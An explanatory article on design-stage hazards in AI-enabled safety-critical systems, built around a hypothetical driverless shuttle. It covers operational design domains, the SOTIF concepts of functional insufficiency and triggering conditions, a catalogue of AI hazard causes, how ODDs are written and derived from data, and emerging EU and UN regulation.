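# Design-Stage Hazards in AI-Enabled Safety-Critical Systems

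## What a design-stage hazard is

A design-stage hazard is a potential source of harm that people create while they scope, specify or design a system, and it can injure someone even if no part breaks. System safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in software-controlled machinery, has dealt with such hazards for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives them new importance because the behaviour of a learned component follows from its developers' choice of task, range of conditions, set of examples and measure of success, rather than from instructions they write line by line.

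A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries office workers around a business park. Its makers designed it to run on the park's own roads, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 25 km/h. They require it to stay at least one metre from people and 30 centimetres from fixed objects. One morning a contractor kneels at the edge of the lane to paint a line. The makers trained the shuttle's detector on thousands of pictures of people standing and walking but hardly any of people kneeling, and it labels the contractor a fixed object. As the shuttle passes 30 centimetres away, the contractor leans back to reach the paint, and the shuttle breaks the contractor's arm. Afterwards the mechanics find nothing to repair. The cameras, brakes and computer all met their specifications. In a sense the detector did too, since no requirement mentioned kneeling people.

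### Harm without a fault

In ISO 26262, the main international standard on malfunctions in road-vehicle electronics, harm means physical injury to people. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, want to include harm that a vehicle does indirectly. Their example is a robotaxi that stops in the road because its software cannot find a safe way forward, and delays a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, but delaying a fire engine endangers people who may be nowhere near the car.

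A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A fault is an abnormal condition in a part or a program, such as a cracked lens or a bug, that can make it fail. ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, which means behaviour that departs from the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its designers' intentions. The shuttle is a counterexample because it behaved as its designers intended.

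Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, makes a more general form of the objection. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives as the first of Leveson's lessons that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A part can work every time and still do the wrong thing in the setting where people use it, and a machine that often breaks down may hurt nobody if it always stops when it fails.

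A later standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and addresses accidents that a search for faults misses. Its central term is functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has malfunctioned. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard's distinction between an incomplete specification and a limit on technical capability. The shuttle had both problems, since its requirements left out people working on the ground and its detector could not recognise them.

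The last element is the triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Here it was a person kneeling in the lane. Until somebody kneels there, the shuttle can run for years with the same insufficiency and not hurt anyone, so a record without injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

(The standard's own wording is less tidy than this. ISO 21448 builds its definitions of both terms on "hazardous behaviour", and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard's diagrams explain hazardous behaviour by means of those same terms. A definition taken from the diagrams would go round in a circle. Starting from the harm and working backwards avoids most of the trouble.)

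### The operational design domain and the levels of automation

The park roads, the daylight, the weather and the speed limit make up the shuttle's operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines the vocabulary of automated driving. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers have "specifically designed" a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 does not define "operating condition" or "restriction", so engineering teams can interpret the definition differently.

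Domain experts have traditionally written the ODD by hand, early in development, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes. The ODD is therefore a design choice that can be wrong before there is any software to test. The idea has also spread beyond cars to Europe's aviation safety agency, which has adapted it. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that the agency applies the ODD to the machine-learning component inside an aircraft system, while SAE applies it to the driving system or feature as a whole. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, on the grounds that most audits of algorithms look at general properties and ignore the setting of use.

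J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task within its ODD and is called an automated driving system (ADS). Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback, which is what happens when the system fails or reaches the edge of its ODD. A Level 3 system may hand over to a person, who has to be ready. A Level 4 system, such as the shuttle, has to bring the vehicle to safety by itself. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

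A driving automation level applies to a feature rather than a car, since one car may offer several features. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the levels on the role the design expects each actor to play, regardless of what that actor does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. "Level 2" therefore reflects what the designers assumed the driver would do, and that assumption may be false.

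### Declared, met and safe conditions

Three sets of conditions help locate a design-stage hazard. D is the set of declared conditions, which the designers say the system covers. R is the set of conditions the system meets in use. S is the set it handles acceptably, including by stopping safely.

D is a text that anyone can look up. R is a fact about the world, partly about its future, and S is a fact about the system that nobody knows completely. S also depends on what counts as harm. The robotaxi that stops dead in its lane handles the situation acceptably if only collisions count as harm, but not if holding up a fire engine also counts.

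Some definitions blur the distinctions between these sets. Shakeri defines the ODD as the part of the wider operational domain in which engineers have designed a system "to operate safely". Safe operation is a reasonable aim, but this definition makes it easy to talk as if everything in D were also in S. D and R are also easy to confuse. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for the real-world conditions of deployment, and notes that these may include conditions outside the ODD. Cappi and colleagues go further and treat the target domain as a superset of the ODD. In practice, D can also include conditions outside R, when designers declare a condition that the system never meets.

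The shuttle gives an example of each case that matters:

| Condition | In D? | In R? | In S? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in daylight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary service |
| Worker kneels in the lane in daylight | Yes | Yes | No | Hazard inside the declared domain |
| Park manager adds an evening run after dark, and nothing prevents it | No | Yes | No | Hazard outside the declared domain |
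| Sudden snow, and the shuttle pulls into a lay-by and stops | No | Yes | Yes | Safe exit |
| Forecast snow, and the manager keeps the shuttle in its shed | No | No | No | No exposure |

Everything dangerous lies in R but outside S. D cuts that region into two pieces:

R ∖ S = [(R ∩ D) ∖ S] ∪ [(R ∖ D) ∖ S]

Here ∩ means "and also in", ∖ means "but not in", and ∪ joins the pieces. The left-hand piece contains conditions that the designers promised to cover but the system does not handle. The right-hand piece contains conditions they did not promise to cover, but where people use the system anyway because nobody prevented that use or made it safe.

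Both happen on real roads. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus because its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear. Buses are ordinary city traffic, so any plausible city ODD would include them. The other is familiar from driver assistance. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the design let the driver use the feature in ways "inconsistent with manufacturer guidance and warnings".

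Suppose that after the accident the shuttle's makers remove roadworks from the ODD and do nothing else. The kneeling contractor is now outside D, but the shuttle still meets roadworks and still cannot handle them. R and S are unchanged, so the hazard remains, now outside D. The dangerous region shrinks only if somebody keeps the system away from the condition, which shrinks R, or improves what the system does there (including stopping), which enlarges S. A narrower ODD helps when it leads to one of these changes.

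Some hazards always remain both inside and outside a system's operational design domain (ODD). The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a system in an open environment will meet novel objects even inside its domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls exits from the ODD inevitable in an open setting, although preventing them has to be a core aim of development. Safety engineers have started to organise their arguments around both cases. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) split the top-level claim that a system is safe into one claim about operation within its defined context and another about operation outside it, and ask for evidence for each.

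### A list of causes

The sets locate a hazard but don't explain how it arose. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful list of 24 causes, which it calls "AI hazards". It uses the term for an underlying reason why a system cannot keep up its intended function, such as wrong labels in the training data. An AI hazard in this sense is a cause of the hazards described above. A follow-up paper, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), uses the less confusing term "AI safety concerns" and treats the list as open to additions.

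The authors took the entries from published literature and adapted them to a single industrial project, a neural network that detects electrical faults in a power grid. They say the list mainly covers deep neural networks. Each entry has one to four references. The list doesn't include figures on how often an entry leads to harm or how serious the harm is, so counting entries is not a sound way to set priorities.

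Schnitzer and colleagues classify each entry on three axes. The first is the life-cycle stage at which to deal with it: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. The second is the mode, which indicates how to deal with it. Technical entries, like overfitting, can be measured with metrics. Socio-technical ones, like discriminatory bias in data, also need social judgement. Procedural ones come from developers' decisions and actions. The third axis is the level, which is either the AI software itself or the whole application, including its hardware and surroundings.

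Seven of the 24 entries are assigned to the scoping stage, and all seven are procedural. Each is also assigned to at least one later stage, while only one of the other 17 is assigned to more than one stage. This is Schnitzer and colleagues' classification, not a measurement, but it fits the intuition that a mistake about scope persists through a project. They see no quantitative method for procedural entries, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to eliminate such mistakes through testing. They suggest that developers write down their reasons and a second person review them. In the 2024 paper's sample requirement for model design, a set number of independent experts must approve the rationale.

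Designers decide early how much to automate. According to the entry on an *inappropriate degree of automation*, highly automated applications may behave unexpectedly. The power-grid network only raises an alert, and a person then decides what to do. But the entry's warning looks one-sided, because the automation in the Williston crash was only partial, and the driver's overreliance on it was part of the problem.

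The same crash complicates the entry on an *inappropriate degree of transparency to end users*. Schnitzer and colleagues reason that transparency raises users' trust and that a lack of transparency can lead to misuse. The park manager who added the evening run may never have learned that darkness was outside the ODD. But raising trust is only worthwhile where the system's performance justifies it, and a driver who trusts a Level 2 feature too much needs to understand more clearly what it cannot do.

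*Inadequate planning of performance requirements* covers measures of success that do not represent the intended function. Suppose one in 500 of the people in the shuttle's test images is kneeling. A detector that misses all of them loses only 0.2 percentage points of its overall detection rate. It can still reach 99 per cent, and a team with no other target would not notice the failure.

*Missing requirements for the implemented hardware* concerns computing power. A computer with too little of it can delay a vehicle's braking even when it is working perfectly. If a lunchtime crowd adds 150 milliseconds to the shuttle's processing time, then at 25 km/h the shuttle travels about a metre further before it begins to brake.

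*Poor model design choices* appear under both scoping and modelling. The 2023 paper cites evidence that standard object detectors recognise light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones. The cause could be biased training data, the loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) or the metrics developers used to judge the result, and each needs a different fix. *Insufficient AI development documentation* injures nobody directly, but it makes such causes much harder to identify. If no one recorded why 30 centimetres was enough around fixed objects, the next team will probably keep the number.

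The authors put the remaining hazard, *inadequate specification of the ODD*, first because testing and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data) both depend on it. The 2024 paper's case study, a camera-based track detector for a driverless regional train, illustrates this dependence. For the robustness tests, its authors assume a properly defined ODD and derive from it six kinds of disturbance to test against, including sensor noise, bad weather and dust on the lens. They admit that it is difficult to show that such a list is complete, and call for a separate search for conditions that nobody has thought of. If the ODD had left out smoke drifting across the line, only that search could have found it.

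## How an operational design domain is written

An ODD starts from what engineers call the concept of operations, a description of who will use the system, where, when and what for. For the shuttle, a paragraph is enough to say that office workers need to get from the car park to three buildings during the day, that all the roads belong to the park, and that one manager looks after the vehicle but does not ride in it. To turn this into an ODD, the makers have to decide which features of the world to mention, which values to allow for each, which combinations to forbid, and who or what will notice when the shuttle passes a limit.

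### Choosing the attributes

A feature of the world that an ODD mentions is an attribute, and most teams start from a published list of them. BSI published one for automated vehicles in 2020, under the name PAS 1883, and an international standard, ISO 34503, followed in 2023. Both sort attributes into three groups:

- Scenery is the fixed setting of a journey, such as zones, lanes, junctions, bridges and roadside structures, including temporary ones.
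- Environmental conditions include weather, light, and particles in the air such as dust and smoke. Connectivity also belongs here, because a radio signal can fade just as daylight can.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle's own motion.

Such a list is useful because it makes people consider things they would not have thought of. The smoke drifting across the railway line would have come up under particles in the air, and the contractor's roadworks under temporary structures. But neither standard would have prompted the shuttle's makers to think about kneeling.

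How the conditions are grouped matters less than which ones are listed. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) were designing a drone and found that the published road-vehicle lists had no place for bird strikes or classes of airspace. In *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, they merged those lists under different headings, including physical infrastructure, objects, connectivity, weather and zones, but rain is still included.

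Their remedy is a procedure for building a new list. A team collects the existing lists, looks for patterns they share, and adds whatever its engineering judgement suggests is missing. It covers the natural surroundings first and then the man-made ones, which include information such as a satellite navigation signal. In each, it looks for things that move or change, things that stay fixed, and sources of interference. Attributes that no earlier list contains can only come from the engineers' judgement, which is the least systematic part of the procedure.

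### Setting values, exclusions and dependencies

An attribute becomes a limit once it has permitted values. The shuttle's makers settle on six attributes:

| Attribute | Group | Permitted values | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Scenery | The park's 2.4 km of mapped private road, with gradients up to 6 per cent | The shuttle compares its position with the map |
| Daylight | Environment | At least 1,000 lux at road level | The park manager, by setting the timetable |
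| Precipitation | Environment | Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour; no snow or hail | A sensor on the roof; the manager also reads the forecast |
| Air temperature | Environment | 3 °C to 35 °C | A thermometer on the shuttle |
| Own speed | Dynamic | Up to 25 km/h when dry, 20 km/h in any rain | The speed controller |
| People nearby | Dynamic | Up to 15 within 20 metres | The detector counts them |

Some of these numbers include a safety margin. The temperature limit is 3 °C because a road can be colder than the air above it, and the makers want to avoid ice.

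The ban on snow and hail is an exclusion. The lower speed in rain is a dependency, meaning a limit on one attribute that changes with the value of another. Say the detector recognises a person 15 metres away in dry weather but only 8 metres away in rain. The software takes half a second to react, and on a wet road the brakes slow the shuttle by 4 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

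d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 25 km/h, or 6.94 metres per second, this comes to 3.5 + 6.0 = 9.5 metres, which is further than the detector's range in rain. At 20 km/h it comes to 6.6 metres. The shuttle then stops with 1.4 metres to spare, enough for the one-metre gap that the makers require around people.

If the shuttle's makers had written six separate ranges, the ODD would have allowed 25 km/h in the rain, because each value is acceptable by itself. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* calls the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between them its ontology. The ranges are often fairly obvious, but many of the relations are almost impossible to define beforehand, especially those involving weather. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible relations.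 Six attributes make 15 pairs, of which the makers have worked through one. Fifty attributes would make 1,225 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

### What the list leaves unsaid

The shuttle's ODD has no row for roadworks, so whether they are inside it depends on the convention for unlisted conditions. Under a restrictive convention, the ODD lists what is allowed and everything else is outside it, while under a permissive one, it lists what is forbidden and everything else is inside.

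The shuttle's makers mix the restrictive and permissive approaches, as people often do without noticing. Within each row they list what is allowed, so fog of frozen droplets is outside the ODD because it counts as neither dry weather nor rain. They are permissive about anything that has no row, so roadworks are inside the ODD, and so was the contractor. If they had declared the whole table restrictive, the same six rows would have put the contractor outside it.

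A restrictive list keeps the makers from promising anything by accident, but it is hard to enforce. A vehicle can check that the rain is below 2.5 mm an hour, but it cannot check that a scene contains nothing unlisted, and nearly every real scene contains something that isn't on the list. A permissive list is easier to enforce because each forbidden item can have its own check, but the makers are then responsible for any condition they forgot to forbid. A mixture of the two is probably right for the shuttle, provided that the makers state whether unlisted conditions are allowed.

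### Assigning the checks

The last column of the table is the easiest for teams to leave out, and its six checks are not equally good. The shuttle can measure its own speed and position well, but it counts people with the same detector that the crowd limit is supposed to protect. If the detector misses kneeling people, it will also undercount the crowd. The daylight limit relies on the manager keeping to the timetable.

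When an ODD excludes a condition, a person or the system must still detect it. If the makers exclude roadworks from the ODD and expect the shuttle to avoid them by itself, the shuttle must be able to recognise them. That may be easier than driving through them safely, since a cone is easier to spot than a kneeling person, but it still requires training data and tests.

### The system's domain and the component's domain

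Aviation engineers distinguish the operational domain of a whole product from the ODD of each layer of its design, whereas the shuttle's table combines the two. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the operational domain as all the foreseeable conditions in which the whole product has to do its job. Engineers then allocate some or all of that domain to each lower layer of the design as that layer's ODD. A machine-learning model therefore has its own ODD, as does the "constituent" around it, which consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

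One example uses a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. A hypothetical machine-learning constituent that helps with take-off has an ODD from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound, and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train a model for those altitudes, so they start the model's own ODD at 0 feet.

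Suppose the aircraft takes off from an airfield 500 feet below sea level. The aircraft is within its operational domain and the constituent is within its ODD, but the model is outside its own. Some other part of the constituent has to detect and handle this, and the designers know they have to build that part because they wrote the constituent's and the model's domains separately.

Kaakai and colleagues also describe what happens if heavy cargo aircraft use the same system. These aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the domain in actual operation might reach Mach 0.5. Either the designers intentionally excluded cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover the omission in service.

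A component's ODD can also be larger than the whole system's domain, to give some robustness. The aviation scheme includes a group of attributes with no obvious counterpart in the three road groups. Kaakai and colleagues call this group system health, and it records whether a function is meant to keep working with, for example, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

The same separation would have helped the shuttle's makers. An accurate ODD for the detector alone would have covered only people who are standing or walking, because those were the people in its training pictures. Comparing it with the shuttle's ODD, which covers people in general, would have revealed the gap before anyone knelt in the road.

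### Deriving an ODD from data

If people are bad at working out dependencies, perhaps records of past operation can supply them. *Defining Operational Conditions* offers a way to do this for any system whose conditions engineers can express as numbers. Each recorded state (18 km/h, 1 mm of rain an hour and 14 °C, say) is a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. Around each recorded point xᵢ the method places a bell-shaped function called a kernel:

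αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Its value is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance, and the matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls in each dimension. The method then combines the kernels into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

Two recorded points that each contribute 0.6 give a state an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so a state with several recorded neighbours scores higher than a state with one. A state belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold ζ.

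The data also determine the kernel widths and the threshold ζ. Points with close neighbours get kernels wide enough to bridge the typical gap between neighbours, and isolated points get much narrower ones, so that a single odd reading does not add a large region to the ODD. To choose ζ, engineers hold back some of the records and decide how often they will accept wrongly excluding a state like those. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, the algorithm takes the one with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until all the examples have affinities below a set limit.

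An older and simpler approach is to draw the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that contains all the points. It handles dependencies between conditions poorly. If the shuttle's logs contain trips at 25 km/h in the dry and at 20 km/h in the heaviest permitted rain, the hull also contains 22 km/h in a light drizzle, which the makers forbid. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers cut a region out of an aircraft system's domain and tested points from inside the hole. The hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of them and the kernel method 4 per cent. When the researchers gave the kernel method examples from the hole, its error fell to about half a per cent.

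The main test used two early versions of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. The researchers already knew the correct ODDs, so they could check the results. They built the derived ODDs from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then tested them on a million new points. Of the points that the method accepted, more than 99 per cent belonged to the known ODD. If it had accepted every point, the figures would have been 79 and 74 per cent. But the method accepted only 59 per cent of the points in the known ODD for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one.

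Those last two figures don't contradict the 10 per cent tolerance the researchers had set for wrongful exclusion. That tolerance applies to future states that resemble the recorded ones, whereas the test points were spread over the whole range of conditions. The method left out large parts of the known ODD that had never come up in the records.

The paper acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. In the previous section's terms, the method builds D from a sample of R without using S. If the manager has run the shuttle after dark for a year without an accident, the logs will include darkness, and so will the derived ODD. Examples of forbidden states help only near the states that have been recorded. The researchers did not test what happens when conditions change between development and use, or when examples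 are mislabelled.

Experts writing an ODD can forbid a dangerous condition that appears in the logs or that nobody has encountered yet, and they can include a safe condition that is new to the system. Their limits also have reasons that an engineer can check. An engineer who wants to raise the shuttle's speed in rain can look up the stopping distance and see whether better brakes would justify the change, but a kernel contains no such reasons. The researchers accept that their method cannot replace exclusions written by experts, and present it as support for them.

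An ODD derived from operating logs may be most useful for checking the written one. If the logs contain states that the written ODD excludes, someone is using the system beyond its limits. The written ODD may also allow states that never appear in the logs, in which case the designers should be able to explain what, other than experience, makes them confident that the system can handle those states.

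### General-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a March 2023 paper by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, proposes writing ODDs for AI systems in general. The main obstacle is that most of a chatbot's conditions, unlike a shuttle's, have no units. Khlaaf suggests five categories of attribute: the application (health or finance, for example), the people involved, the routes by which harm can enter or leave the system, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and computing power. The category for people includes the role of any human who is supposed to supervise the system, since "a human in the loop" can mean anything from someone who corrects errors to someone who is merely present.

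Khlaaf argues that without an ODD nobody can assess the risk of a general model, because it has too many uses and each brings its own risks. The solution is to assess each intended use separately. Aviation regulators already work this way: they certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose.

The argument is sound but incomplete. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters has something definite to assess, but the five categories describe uses, and an ODD must also let someone tell whether a given input is inside it. A rain sensor gives a number to compare with 2.5 mm an hour, but no comparable instrument exists for "finance", and a request to translate a letter may also be a request for medical advice if the letter describes symptoms. Because anyone can type anything into an open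 text box, a written limit on topics needs a second system to classify the requests, and that classifier will also fail on some inputs.

The developer can instead restrict the inputs, for instance by replacing the text box with a form or by accepting only documents from one hospital's records. This makes the ODD enforceable but gives up much of what made a general model attractive. A developer that sells a model for every purpose probably can't write an ODD like the shuttle's, so whoever builds a narrower product on top of the model has to write one for that product.

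### Where the law requires a declared scope

The clearest ODD duty already in force is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must establish the conditions and boundaries of the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise them. In the 2022 text, these include rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, lane markings, the category of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

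The shuttle would fail the 2022 version because its daylight row relies on the manager's timetable, which is not enough if the vehicle itself has to recognise time of day and light intensity.

The choice of ODD also affects how safe the vehicle has to be. The 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A manufacturer that declares only quiet roads in good weather therefore has to match human drivers in those conditions, where they do well. The rule is sensible because it stops a company from looking good merely by picking easy conditions.

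On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for two parallel sets of rules, which are at different stages. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported the vote as their adoption. This was premature for UN Regulation No. 185, the set that works through government approval of vehicles. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the underlying treaty six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object. In early December 2026, almost two months of that period remained.

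The other set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a separate treaty that includes the United States. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, manufacturers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, environmental conditions and key dynamic elements, similar to the three groups in the road standards. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt the rules into national law, and must give written notice of the reason if it concludes that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

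Both sets rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe) and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The safety case argues for safety within a stated scope, so much depends on how well the manufacturer has written the ODD. Draft guidance for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, attaches an ODD to each driving feature, so one vehicle may need several. Officials and industry have begun to work out how to put this into practice, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a first workshop on 15 October.

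The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "intended purpose". This means the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems will have to state this purpose and manage the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

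An intended purpose can be much vaguer than an ODD. "Carrying passengers around a business park" could pass for one, and it contains no number that anyone could check. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside the Act's direct requirements in any case, because the EU regulates them through their own laws and the Commission only has to take the Act into account when it writes new rules under those laws. (Medical devices have their own version of intended use, which comes up later with training data and tests.)

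In a concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the parameters of the machine-learning constituent's ODD and trace them to the parameters of the whole system's operational domain, much as Kaakai and colleagues propose. The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal proposals for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which has no legal force until the agency adopts a final text.

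## How an operational design domain falls short

The shuttle's ODD sets limits for all six of its attributes and assigns a person or system to check each one. It still has at least five defects, and a careful reviewer could miss all of them.

### Five defects in the shuttle's domain

The simplest shortfall is a missing attribute. The daylight row sets a minimum of 1,000 lux, but no row covers the position of the sun. On a clear December morning, the sun shines straight along one of the park's roads, the light is far above the minimum, and the camera image washes out to white. The detector then doesn't pick up a pedestrian until they are only 4 metres away. The daylight row may even have made the gap harder to spot, because it can easily make a team feel that it has dealt with light.

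A category can be too coarse to separate safe cases from unsafe ones, as "people" was. The roof sensor measures how much rain falls, and the ODD allows up to 2.5 mm an hour. For the same amount of water, drizzle has many more and smaller drops than a shower, so it scatters more light. Suppose the makers measured the detector's 8-metre range in showers, but its range in drizzle is only 6 metres. The shuttle needs 6.6 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so it could hit someone while the sensor shows 1 mm an hour, well within the limit. The makers could treat drizzle separately or, better, measure visibility, which the camera depends on.

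Permitted values can be dangerous in combination. The makers dealt with speed and rain, but they worked out the stopping distance for level ground, and the ODD allows gradients of up to 6 per cent. On a slope that steep, gravity takes about 0.6 metres per second every second off the braking, which leaves 3.4 instead of 4. The stopping distance from 20 km/h becomes

d = 2.8 + 4.5 = 7.3 metres

In rain, the detector recognises a person at 8 metres. If the shuttle is also going downhill at speed, it stops 70 centimetres from the person, but its makers require at least a metre. The shuttle meets this requirement under any two of these conditions, but not all three. Limiting its speed to 19 km/h downhill in rain would fix the problem.

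Conditions can also change during a trip. The park manager deals with daylight by setting the timetable, but that controls only when the shuttle leaves. Late on a winter afternoon, the light might fall by 60 lux a minute. If a trip takes ten minutes, a shuttle that leaves in 1,100 lux arrives in 500, half the minimum. It needs 1,600 lux at departure to stay inside its ODD throughout the trip. Such a margin works for dusk because dusk is predictable, but it doesn't help with a fire drill that puts forty people on the road in a minute, which the shuttle has to detect and respond to during the trip.

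The last defect, which is harder to repair, is that an ODD can make sense to people without matching the conditions in which the model fails. Suppose the shuttle's detector works well in rain but often misses people standing in front of the striped cladding on one of the buildings. Nobody would think to add a row for cladding, because humans can see a person in front of stripes as easily as a person in front of a hedge.

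Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this mismatch is general. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and road users, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and nothing guarantees that the network's distinctions will match people's. They give the example of a widely used object detector that labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. They warn engineers not to assume that conditions people find difficult, such as fog or rain, will be equally difficult for the model. In their view, tightening the written ODD or adding training data will "at best" plug a few more holes and may create false confidence.

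Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description for designing the model, then probe the finished model to find out where it works. Engineers would use the gaps to choose protections elsewhere in the system, and would retrain only if a gap was severe and they had no better way to deal with it. Somebody has to translate the model's internal divisions into terms a safety engineer can use, and each retraining may move those divisions. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Their short position paper includes no experiment, so it makes the mismatch plausible but does not measure its size.

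There is at least some evidence from practice. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman recalls that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction, where people wear yellow. An ODD that listed pedestrians, dry weather and daylight would still have covered a person in a yellow coat on a sunny day.

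### Too many conditions to list

A team can repair most of these defects once it knows about them. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that developers of cars for open roads will find enough of them in the foreseeable future.

Koopman (2018) imagines a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and a company that tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it sees. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the testers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. But if the same overall rate comes from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, they see only about 1 per cent of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

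For n kinds of surprise that each occur λ times per mile, the average rate that remains after T miles of testing and fixing is

nλe^(−λT)

With 100 kinds, λT is 10 and almost none of the accident rate remains. With 100,000 kinds, λT is 0.01, and halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles. Both vehicles have the same accident rate before testing, so the company can't use that rate to tell which case it faces. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when individually very rare events add up to a large share of the total. Koopman's 2018 slides suggest, with a question mark, that real roads are like this. Whether they are is still an empirical question.

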